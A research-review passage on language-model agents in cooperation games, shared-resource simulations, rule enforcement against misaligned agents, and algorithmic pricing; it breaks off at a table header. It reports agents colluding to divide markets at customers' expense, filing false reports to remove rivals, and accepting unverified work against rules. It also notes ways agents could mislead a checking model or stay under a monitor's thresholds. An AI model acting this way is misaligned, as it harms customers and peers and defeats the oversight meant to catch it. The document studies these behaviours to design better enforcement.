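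## Experiments on cooperation among language-model agents

A language-model agent runs on a model that its developer has already trained on a large body of text and taught to follow instructions. Researchers describe the game, and often a goal, in a prompt. In each round, a program sends the model the rules and a record of earlier rounds, and the model replies with an action, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Researchers usually leave the model's parameters unchanged during the game, so the agent adapts only by responding to that record.

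The reinforcement learners in Clean Up needed thousands of episodes to discover that cleaning the river was worthwhile. A language model can suggest a quota in the first round, draft a contract or vote on a law, because its training text describes such things. But researchers have less control over its goal, because they set it with a sentence instead of a reward function, and the model's behaviour can depend heavily on the wording.

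### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues followed their theorem on repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts with an experiment on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning step. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own total points. The agents played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2
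- a public goods game with three players, in which each contributed unit returns 0.5 to everyone
- a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5
- a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return

The researchers ran every combination of models three times, except under reputation, where partners changed at random each round. The agents made more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

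| Arrangement | Equal mix of the six models | After selection for success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, five of the six models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in the two-player games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

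The last column comes from replicator dynamics, in which Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the more successful ones spread for 1,000 steps. Without an arrangement, GPT-4o was eliminated and most of the remaining cooperation disappeared. Under repetition, mediators and contracts, cooperation was almost complete by the end. The calculation changed the models' shares but not their behaviour. An operator may be unable to remove unsuccessful models in this way when other companies own some of the agents.

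### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem guarantees that each arrangement has a cooperative equilibrium. It does not cover how much reasoning an agent needs, or how far it must rely on the others, to conclude that cooperating is worthwhile.

Contracts require the least of agents, because under a well-designed contract cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do, and an agent doesn't have to predict their behaviour. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case. The agents also voted on the proposals, so one good contract was often enough for the whole group. The gains were uneven, though. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it could have earned from full cooperation alone, while Claude averaged 0.56.

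GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator, and one refusal can end cooperation for everyone else. Once selection had reduced the share of these two models, mediators did as well as contracts.

In repeated games, the first move matters because the other players respond to it. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

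Cooperation is even harder to sustain through reputation, where an agent meets a new partner each round and has to judge it from its record. A defection in that record may be either free-riding or justified punishment. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, models other than Gemini defected in 50 to 100% of first rounds, so many records began with a defection. Agents then defected at least 80% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs.

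More detailed records reduced cooperation, although the theorem relies on them to distinguish free-riding from punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also worked better when the researchers lowered the continuation probability, which should have weakened the incentive to cooperate. The agents were therefore not following the equilibrium in the proof. Under repetition, changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 made no difference, but we would also expect this of rational agents, because a grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma whenever the probability is at least 0.5.

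### Shared fisheries and their successors

Many experiments on groups of language models build on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents repeatedly decide how much to take from a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake, and discuss their choices between rounds. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve the resource. Cooperation improved when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount.

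In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a similar fishery write their own laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each proposal, the agents vote on it, and an approved law runs automatically every round. The experiment therefore tests whether agents adopt useful rules more than whether they keep to them.

Each of the five agents must catch 7 fish per round, so together they need 35. Fish left in the lake double by the next round, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 per round indefinitely. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the agents had expelled someone. With plentiful fish, 75% of runs succeeded when agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% when they could not, over 40 runs of each version with eight models. The difference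 was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

When the lake's capacity fell to 56, it could supply only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents. Only 2.5% of groups with lawmaking succeeded, and no groups without it did. Laws to expel a named agent were the second most common kind of proposal across the experiment, but only 1.6% of them passed. When Rehm put the same expulsion law to agents in a controlled vote, 8% approved it if the preview named the agent that would have to leave at once, and 55% approved it if the expulsion would take effect only in a later crisis. Showing agents the full program did not eliminate this difference.

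Voting cannot fully explain the failure, though Rehm attributes much of it to voting. When one agent could enact laws alone, every expulsion law passed, yet only 15% of groups succeeded. A shared treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all their members.

GovSim's agents are told how their catch relates to their payoff. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld this information, partly because a model may otherwise repeat a strategy memorized from its training text. Each agent chose how hard to fish and learned from its own results and those of a few others. It could also give up some of its own payoff to punish another agent. The group voted each round on a norm written in ordinary language.

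The choice of language model mattered more than whether the agents started with altruistic or selfish beliefs. When fish regrew quickly, groups running DeepSeek-R1 often survived to the 50-round limit, while groups running GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds. Some altruistic groups running smaller models starved because they caught too few fish.

Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the design for three of the models. Groups that could neither vote nor see others' results lasted 16 rounds on average. Groups that could see others' results but not vote lasted only 18, perhaps because the agents imitated short-term winners. Groups that could vote but not see others' results lasted 27. With voting alone, GPT-4o lasted only 17 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32. An explicit shared norm can therefore help, but only if the agents can propose a suitable one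 and follow it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replaced the fishery with an energy reserve. Four copies of the same model acted as electricity users with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Unless they cut back, they needed a total of 11 kWh from the reserve each night. The researchers instructed each agent to maintain its own supply throughout the run and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate or see each other's withdrawals.

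The reserve regrew fastest when it was half full. All three models preserved it when its maximum regrowth was at least 11 kWh per round. When the maximum was 10 kWh, the reserve averaged 13 to 36% below the half-full level, depending on the model, and at 9.17 kWh it averaged 39 to 58% below. The agents could have avoided this by cutting flexible demand or contributing more of their surplus. Instead, they met their immediate needs and later had less energy themselves.

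Selfishness alone does not explain this. The researchers calculated that selfish optimisers would preserve the reserve if they gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before. At 90%, they would deplete it about as much as the worst-performing models did. If these weights are read as the probability that the run continues after each round, they correspond to expecting 20 rounds and 10 rounds. The runs lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this, so they may have planned badly or expected the run to end sooner.

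### Whether agents respond to the stakes

An agent that cooperates because it benefits from doing so should stop when it no longer benefits. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys all remaining savings with probability p.

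Each player keeps 20 if everyone contributes 20, and expects to keep 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes. The group therefore does best to contribute just enough to reach the target when p is above one half, and to contribute nothing when p is below one half. When p = 0, contributing benefits nobody.

Huynh and colleagues first used a prompt that called the pool a "climate account" and did not state the player's own goal. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk, and four also contributed when there was no risk. They then removed the moral wording, which changed little at zero risk, and added a statement that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions per player in groups of six copies of the same model.

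| Model | No stated goal, no risk | Cash goal, no risk | Cash goal, 10% risk | Cash goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to remove a 10% risk of losing everything, so the contributions at 10% risk are not necessarily mistakes, but caution cannot explain paying when there is no risk. When asked separately, three of the models could usually say which choice had the higher expected payoff, but their contributions hardly changed between low and high risk.

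The agents responded to each other, though often poorly. When five scripted partners contributed 4 units every round, Grok 4.20 contributed an average of 16.2 units after they had secured the target. The prompt listed past contributions but not the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the excess.

Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the Gemini agents contributed exactly their share and left no margin. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups contributed slightly more than necessary, so they could reach the target despite the same shortfall. One small violation can therefore defeat a rule that works only when everyone follows it exactly, even if no agent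 is trying to exploit the others.

### Which agents spread

If users copy the agents that earn the most, cooperation also depends on which agents those are. To study populations of hundreds, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to describe strategies in words and then turn them into programs (*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*). They requested either selfish strategies or ones that favoured the group. Each program then played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256, and received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

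The selfish strategies differed between models. In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies produced nearly the lowest possible total payoff when they were in the majority. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish strategies cooperated much more often until the final round, and groups made up only of these strategies still did well. With strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the total payoff collapsed when around 40% of strategies were group-minded. The game doubled each contribution and split it among all players, so if 40% of a group contributed, each contributor got only 0.8, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody contributed.

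Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher earnings. The table shows the total payoff after 2,000 generations, on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Part of this difference comes from the payoffs. In the public goods game, a contribution returned 0.5 to its contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consisted entirely of cooperative strategies, and these groups' high earnings attracted imitators.

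Increasing the population has a different effect from increasing the group size. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and varied the population. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, because a player that contributes less than others in its group always earns more than they do, even if it causes the group to fail. At 90% risk, the groups that selection produced reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if a model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups of six, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because a player that made its own group fail earned less than players in other groups.

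Selection had the opposite effect in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment because the arrangements they tested made cooperation profitable. The programs in Willis and colleagues' experiment also played repeatedly, but they could not tell who was free-riding, and any retaliation hurt cooperators too.

### A norm or merely similar behaviour

Agents that all contribute the same amount may be following a norm, copying each other or making the same calculation. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to distinguish these cases by asking agents about their expectations. Twelve agents, in three groups each round, played the public goods example for 20 rounds, and each had 10 units per round instead of 1. The models were GPT-4o-mini and three small open models.

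After each round, every agent privately reported what it thought others typically contributed and what it thought they ought to contribute. The program showed each agent its own reports before its next decision. This raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units, depending on the model. Asking the questions therefore changed the behaviour that the answers were meant to explain, so the answers cannot show what agents expect when they are not asked.

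Agents came to agree over time. In groups that held discussions, the standard deviation of their reports fell from 0.85 to 0.10 units for typical behaviour and from 1.01 to 0.32 units for proper behaviour. An agent that contributed 1 unit less than it thought proper tended to contribute about 0.2 units more in the next round. This is some evidence of a norm, because the agents moved towards a standard as well as towards what others were doing.

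GPT-4o-mini was an exception. Its contributions moved towards what it reported as typical but not detectably towards what it reported as proper, and a quarter of its reports gave no view on what was proper. Contributions alone would not have revealed this difference.

Agents also rated each other, and those with low ratings had less chance of choosing their future partners. This works like a mild sanction, but agents that had contributed too little corrected their behaviour much more in response to group discussion than to their ratings.

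To test stability, the researchers replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers that initially believed half the usual contribution was proper. When the group had already played 20 rounds, the newcomers almost caught up with the others within five rounds. When it had played only ten, some of the gap remained. The established group could thus bring newcomers into line, but these newcomers were able to change their beliefs, so the test does not show how the group would cope with an agent that permanently withheld contributions.

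### Reasoning and free-riding

In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to free-ride in public goods games. Li and Shirado reported a similar decline in cooperation. These findings raised the concern that more capable agents would be harder to keep to shared rules.

Newer results suggest that reasoning is not the only cause of defection. In Tewolde and colleagues' games without an arrangement, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning also defected consistently. The researchers speculate, but did not test, that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models. The instruction to maximise points may also have made all the models more selfish.

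Reasoning also did little harm when cooperating benefited the agent. Under mediators, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without it. Under repetition, it scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it. In Rehm's fishery with too few fish for everyone, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. But all eleven successful groups had removed members, so an operator who wanted to protect every agent might not see this as an improvement. DeepSeek-R1, which survived longest in Gupta and colleagues' rich environment, is also a reasoning model, but it differs from the other models in other ways too.

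These results fit the view that reasoning helps a model pursue the goal it has adopted. An agent that maximizes only its own points should free-ride in a single public goods round, but it may have reason to limit its catch in a fishery shared over many rounds. The evidence is limited because few of these experiments compare the same model with and without reasoning.

### Instructed goals and familiar games

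An agent that defects after a prompt tells it to maximise its own points is following an instruction, so its defection is weak evidence of what its training would otherwise lead it to pursue. Tewolde and colleagues' experiment is therefore best read as a test of whether each arrangement works on agents with selfish instructions, not of how selfish the models are. The same caution applies to apparent altruism. In one of Rehm's controlled votes, changing one sentence of the prompt raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

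But the instructions do not fully determine how agents behave. Grok 4.20 gave up nearly all its money at zero risk even when the prompt said that only its own cash mattered. When Willis and colleagues asked three models for selfish strategies, the models produced very different ones. Such differences between models given the same prompt must come from the models themselves, including their training, though they may reflect poor understanding as well as different objectives. Instructed goals are also relevant because companies often direct their agents with written instructions. Experiments that change the model by further training, such as those on agents fine-tuned to be misaligned, test learned objectives more directly.

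Models may also recognise a textbook game and repeat an answer they have read. Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspected that this game was either simpler or more common in the training text. Recognising the game could make a model more or less cooperative, since textbooks describe both the selfish equilibrium and the success of tit-for-tat.

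Changing the wording rules out only the simplest form of this problem. When Huynh and colleagues removed their game's name and moral language, most models contributed about as much as before. A model could still have recognised the rules, or worked out an equal share from the target and the number of rounds. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs, which makes a memorised answer harder to apply, and the energy reserve looks less like a standard game. In both settings, many groups overused the resource or failed to sustain themselves. An agent that cooperates when the prompt lists the payoffs may therefore fail to cooperate over a shared computing budget, where it first has to notice that its own use affects the others.

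## Experiments on enforcing rules against language-model agents that break them

Two experiments from 2026 gave language-model agents explicit rules that some or all of them had reason to break, and compared ways of enforcing those rules. In one, the agents could report each other, while in the other an automatic monitor warned and fined them.

### Agents trained or told to misbehave

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, built three simulated worlds, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

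- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents each post an advertisement, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite. An agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
- In chatbot competition, two agents at a time answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. The winner gets 1. The rules come from OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use.
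- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents each take up to 100 fish per round from a lake that can hold 3,000. An agent's reward is its catch. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code of conduct, require sustainable fishing.

Half the agents in each world were misaligned, and the researchers produced them in two ways. To imitate unintended misalignment, they fine-tuned the model Qwen3-Next-80B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. These examples were unrelated to the three worlds, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The compliant half received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code.

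The researchers wrote three prompts to imitate deliberate misuse. The mildest instructed an agent to win at all costs and ignore ethics. Another also included a hint that the agent could use the enforcement system against rivals, and the last explicitly instructed it to do so. The compliant agents in these runs had a friendly prompt with a request to report violations.

Every agent's instructions included the rules and a warning that violators could lose their place. The fine-tuned misaligned agents still broke the rules much more often than the compliant ones, for example by inventing product claims and user endorsements.

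### False reports against rivals

In the simplest version, any report permanently removed its target. In the marketing and chatbot worlds, the fine-tuned misaligned agents filed mostly false reports, and the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, and the system removed misaligned agents faster than compliant ones.

Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what an agent gains from removing a rival. With 16 marketing agents, the average agent gets 4 of the 64 votes. Removing any rival raises this to about 4.3, whether or not the rival broke a rule. In the fishery, the stock regrows by at most 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of the 20 agents. An agent that catches 100 fish takes nearly nine times its share, so a selfish agent gains most by removing the heaviest harvesters, who are also the rule-breakers.

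The agents' written reasoning supports this explanation. Some misaligned agents wrote that they were reporting an agent because its product competed with theirs, and no compliant agent reasoned this way. Increasing the harmful training from 10,000 to 20,000 examples also led to more false reports. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

Part of the gap in report accuracy between worlds could simply reflect how common violations were, since even random accusations are more often correct where more agents break the rules. In a sample of transcripts, the researchers' automated judge flagged 31% of agents in the marketing world, 56% in the chatbot world and 55% in the fishery. These rates might help explain why reports were more accurate in the fishery than in marketing, but they cannot easily explain the difference between the fishery and the chatbot world. Ye and Steinhardt also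 told the chatbot agents to think about improving their leaderboard position and about whether their last opponent deserved a report. They added this instruction because agents had rarely considered reporting, so the false reports in that world were not entirely spontaneous.

In the marketing and chatbot worlds, the prompted agents needed at least a hint about abusing reports before they filed false ones as often as the fine-tuned agents did. In the fishery, even the mildest prompt produced so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt infer that fine-tuned agents adapt to the incentives while prompted ones attack indiscriminately. However, only the prompted agents ran on a version of the model that reasons before answering, which could also explain some of the difference.

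### A reliability score for reporters

Another version of the system checked reports before acting on them. A very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the target's recent public actions and the reporter's stated reason, and the system removed the target only if the model found a clear violation. But an agent whose report failed the check faced no penalty and could file another in the next round. A harsher version removed the reporter when a report failed the check, which also punished honest mistakes.

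Ye and Steinhardt's better solution keeps a reliability score for each reporter:

1. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3.
2. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to a suspicion total for the target.
3. Once that total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the target, and the system removes it if the model finds a clear violation.
4. The system updates the score of every agent that contributed to the total, then resets the total to zero.

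If v of an agent's reports have proved valid, its score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty).

In the basic version, each false report adds 1 to the penalty. In the escalating version, the first false report adds 3, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The table shows the score of an agent that has filed only false reports, and how many valid reports it would need to bring its score back to 2/3.

| False reports | Basic score | Valid reports to recover | Escalating score | Valid reports to recover |
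|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. Under the escalating version, an agent that has made three false reports would have to report the same target seven times to trigger one alone. Escalation also stops agents from mixing true and false reports to protect their scores. Out of 300 reports, an agent can make 100 false ones and still have a score of 2/3 under the basic version, but it can make only nine false ones under the escalating version.

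The same formula penalises honest reporters over time. Suppose an agent's reports fail the check 10% of the time, through its own errors or the small model's. Its score is 0.67 after 20 reports, but falls to 0.36 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the score tends to zero for any constant rate of false reports. This matters little in 15 rounds, but a platform that ran for years would end up ignoring its honest reporters unless it stopped counting old mistakes.

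### How well each system picked out violators

For each system, the researchers tracked what share of rule-breakers it had removed, and what share of the agents that never broke a rule. They combined the two shares into a score that equals 1 if removal is random. If both shares rise in proportion, the score is their ratio, so a score of 3 means that rule-breakers were three times as likely to be removed as the other agents.

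| System | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse reports | Chatbot, told to abuse reports | Fishery, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
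| Basic reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best against agents told to abuse the system, because they filed many false reports and were therefore easy to identify. Against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot world, it did worse than removing agents at random. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of world and type of misaligned agent, so they are the safer choice when an operator does not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. In the researchers' main comparison, their best system removed half as many innocent agents as the simplest one while removing the same share of rule-breakers.

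A system can score high while leaving most rule-breakers in place. One that removes 30% of them and 5% of the innocent agents scores about 6, while one that removes 90% and 30% scores about 3. Small gaps between scores mean little. When the researchers varied the size of the escalating penalty against the mildest prompt in the chatbot world, the scores were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64, with no pattern.

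### Fines in a market with two firms

In *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested their proposal to govern groups of agents through public rules and automatic sanctions instead of relying on each agent's training. Two language-model agents run competing firms that sell the same two products, A and B. One firm can make A for 40 per unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. A product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale.

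If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other, and earns 1,444. If each makes only its cheaper product, the most profitable quantity is 60 units, the price rises from 63 to 70, and each firm earns 1,800. A firm that broke this division by also selling 20 units of its rival's product would earn 2,000 until the rival responded. By dividing the market, the firms therefore cooperate at their customers' expense.

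The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rule. In the second, their prompts contained a written prohibition on collusion, market division and restricting output, with a warning that someone might monitor their decisions. In the third, a program monitored the market every round for synchronised changes in output, unusually similar output, high concentration and specialisation. It applied a public schedule of sanctions:

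- a warning
- fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200
- suspension from the market for a fixed period, such as five rounds

Firms could regain good standing by diversifying their output for several rounds. Each round's prompt included the firm's own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally between three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

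| | No rule | Written prohibition | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average rating, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

A run generally counted as severe if a firm put more than about 84% of its output into one product, compared with 64% under competition. Sanctions lowered the average rating for all six pairs of models. They were also used constantly. 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction, and the total was 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The fines fit the earlier condition for deterrence, since even the lowest would leave a colluding firm with 1,170, less than it would earn by competing.

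The design favoured the sanctions in two ways. First, the researchers used pilot runs to discard sanction schedules that failed to reduce severe collusion, though they then fixed the schedule and collected new data. They report no similar search for the best-worded prohibition. Second, the monitor tracked the same specialisation and concentration used to rate collusion, and sent firms notices instructing them to diversify.

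Firms could satisfy that measure and still overcharge customers. Suppose they cut the total output of each product from 73 to 60 units but keep their competitive market shares. The price would rise to 70, the same as if they had divided the market, and each firm would earn 1,582 instead of 1,444, but the collusion rating would be 0. The monitor's other two signals might detect this, but the main results do not include prices, so they cannot show whether customers benefited.

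Specialisation can also arise without collusion if each firm learns which product it makes more cheaply. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) therefore tests for the enforcement that defines collusion, rather than inferring collusion from market outcomes.

### What a written rule achieves alone

In both experiments, many agents broke rules that were in their instructions. Ye and Steinhardt had no condition without rules, so their results cannot show how many violations the rules prevented. In the market experiment, severe collusion occurred in 45 of 90 runs without the written prohibition and 40 of 90 with it. This difference is compatible with anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of 9. With the prohibition, the average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

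Neither experiment seems to have been independently replicated. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closest, with a simulated pricing duopoly that measured prices directly. When the prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents priced above the competitive level in 76% of runs. A written warning reduced overpricing but did not eliminate it. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level. This supports the view that payoffs influence these agents more reliably than prohibitions do, although a warning may still help.

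In the market experiment, however, sanctions brought feedback as well as changed payoffs. Each round, firms under sanctions learned that the monitor had flagged them and what to do about it. No condition gave them this feedback without the fines, so its separate effect is unknown.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) separated the two in a different task. Two agents check each other's work and may accept it only after seeing a complete log, but the logs are too long to send. Each correct verdict earns 10 points, so agents learn to accept good work without the log. Once pairs had formed this habit, Cahyono either deducted 10 points for each such acceptance without explanation or added an audit message that named the violation. The table shows how often both agents still accepted work without the log.

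| Model | No penalty | Unexplained penalty | Penalty and audit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, and the message produced a large fall in only one model. But the penalty was weak, because it only cancels the 10 points for correctly accepting good work. An agent that is sure the work is good gains nothing by rejecting it. The fines in the market experiment were larger than the gain from collusion. Cahyono's result therefore does not show that fines are useless, but it suggests the notices may have contributed to the sanctions' effect.

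### Enforcement as a way to compete

When a sanction harms its target's competitive position, rivals have a reason to trigger it, as Ye and Steinhardt observed directly. Firms in the market experiment had a similar incentive, because while one firm is suspended, the other can earn about 3,025 per round, more than twice its competitive profit. But firms could not report each other, and the monitor read only market data, so the experiment does not show whether they would have abused a reporting system.

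The temptation grows with the severity of the sanction. In a marketing world with 16 agents, removing a rival after the first round brings an agent about 0.27 extra votes in each of the remaining 14 rounds, or 3.7 in total. Suspending the rival for a single round would bring only 0.27. A fine that leaves the rival in the market may bring no extra votes. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspension or reduced visibility as alternatives to removal but did not test them.

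Milder sanctions do not stop an agent that breaks a rule whatever the penalty, and it will continue until someone removes it. The market experiment did not include such an agent. Its firms were all told to maximise profit, so fines worked against their goal. Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents are therefore a harder test of enforcement.

### Judges, monitors and the choice of models

Ye and Steinhardt relied on a language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge which agents had broken a rule. It missed 20 to 24% of the agents that a stronger model identified as violators. They conclude that their estimates of violations are conservative. But the same errors inflate the number of false reports, because an accurate report against a violator that GPT-5 mini missed counts as false. In the chatbot sample, the stronger model found violations by 28% of the agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared. Agents therefore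 probably abused reporting somewhat less often than the figures suggest, although their written reasoning shows that some did abuse it.

The small model that checks reports reads the reporter's explanation, so a skilled agent could write one designed to mislead it. Ye and Steinhardt say they did not test attacks on the checking model. The fixed program in the market experiment cannot be misled this way, but firms could learn its thresholds and stay just inside them.

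Ye and Steinhardt repeated the false-report experiment with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, and again found mostly false reports in the marketing and chatbot worlds and mostly accurate ones in the fishery. They did not report testing the improved systems with a second model.

Larger groups may also collude less readily than results from two-firm markets suggest. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that patient language-model sellers raised prices 36% above the competitive benchmark in groups of three, 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. Pairing language models with a simpler type of learning algorithm prevented sustained coordination. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing models in their market experiment, but their mixed pairs consisted only of language models with the same goal.

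### Removing violators or the cause of violations

Cahyono also tested replacing one member of a colluding pair. If the reward had stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, many pairs were again accepting each other's unverified work within five episodes, even when the newcomer ran on a different model. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour, at least when no reward was offered.

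The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, then planted faulty work. Agents that had previously ignored the rule accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases. The rule they had been breaking had prevented them from approving good work, so this remedy may not help when agents profit from the violation itself, as the two firms did by dividing their market.

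## Evidence from deployed pricing algorithms and agent platforms

Pricing software has the longest record of any deployed technology in which agents with their own objectives work under a shared rule. Each firm's software sets prices to increase that firm's profit, and the shared rule is competition law. Cooperating can therefore mean breaking the rule, as it did for the four price-setting firms described at the start.

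### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Automatic pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the price reports to estimate how the software affected margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. The January 2021 draft covers every German station from 2016 to 2018.

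There is no public record of which stations use the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from abrupt changes in three measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, the average size of the changes, and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. They found the week with the sharpest break in each measure, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

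Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in ways that affect margins. A good manager might buy the software but would also earn higher margins without it. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters can subsidise the software and train staff, but its decision to do so should not depend on the manager of one station.

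| Stations or markets | Change in average margin |
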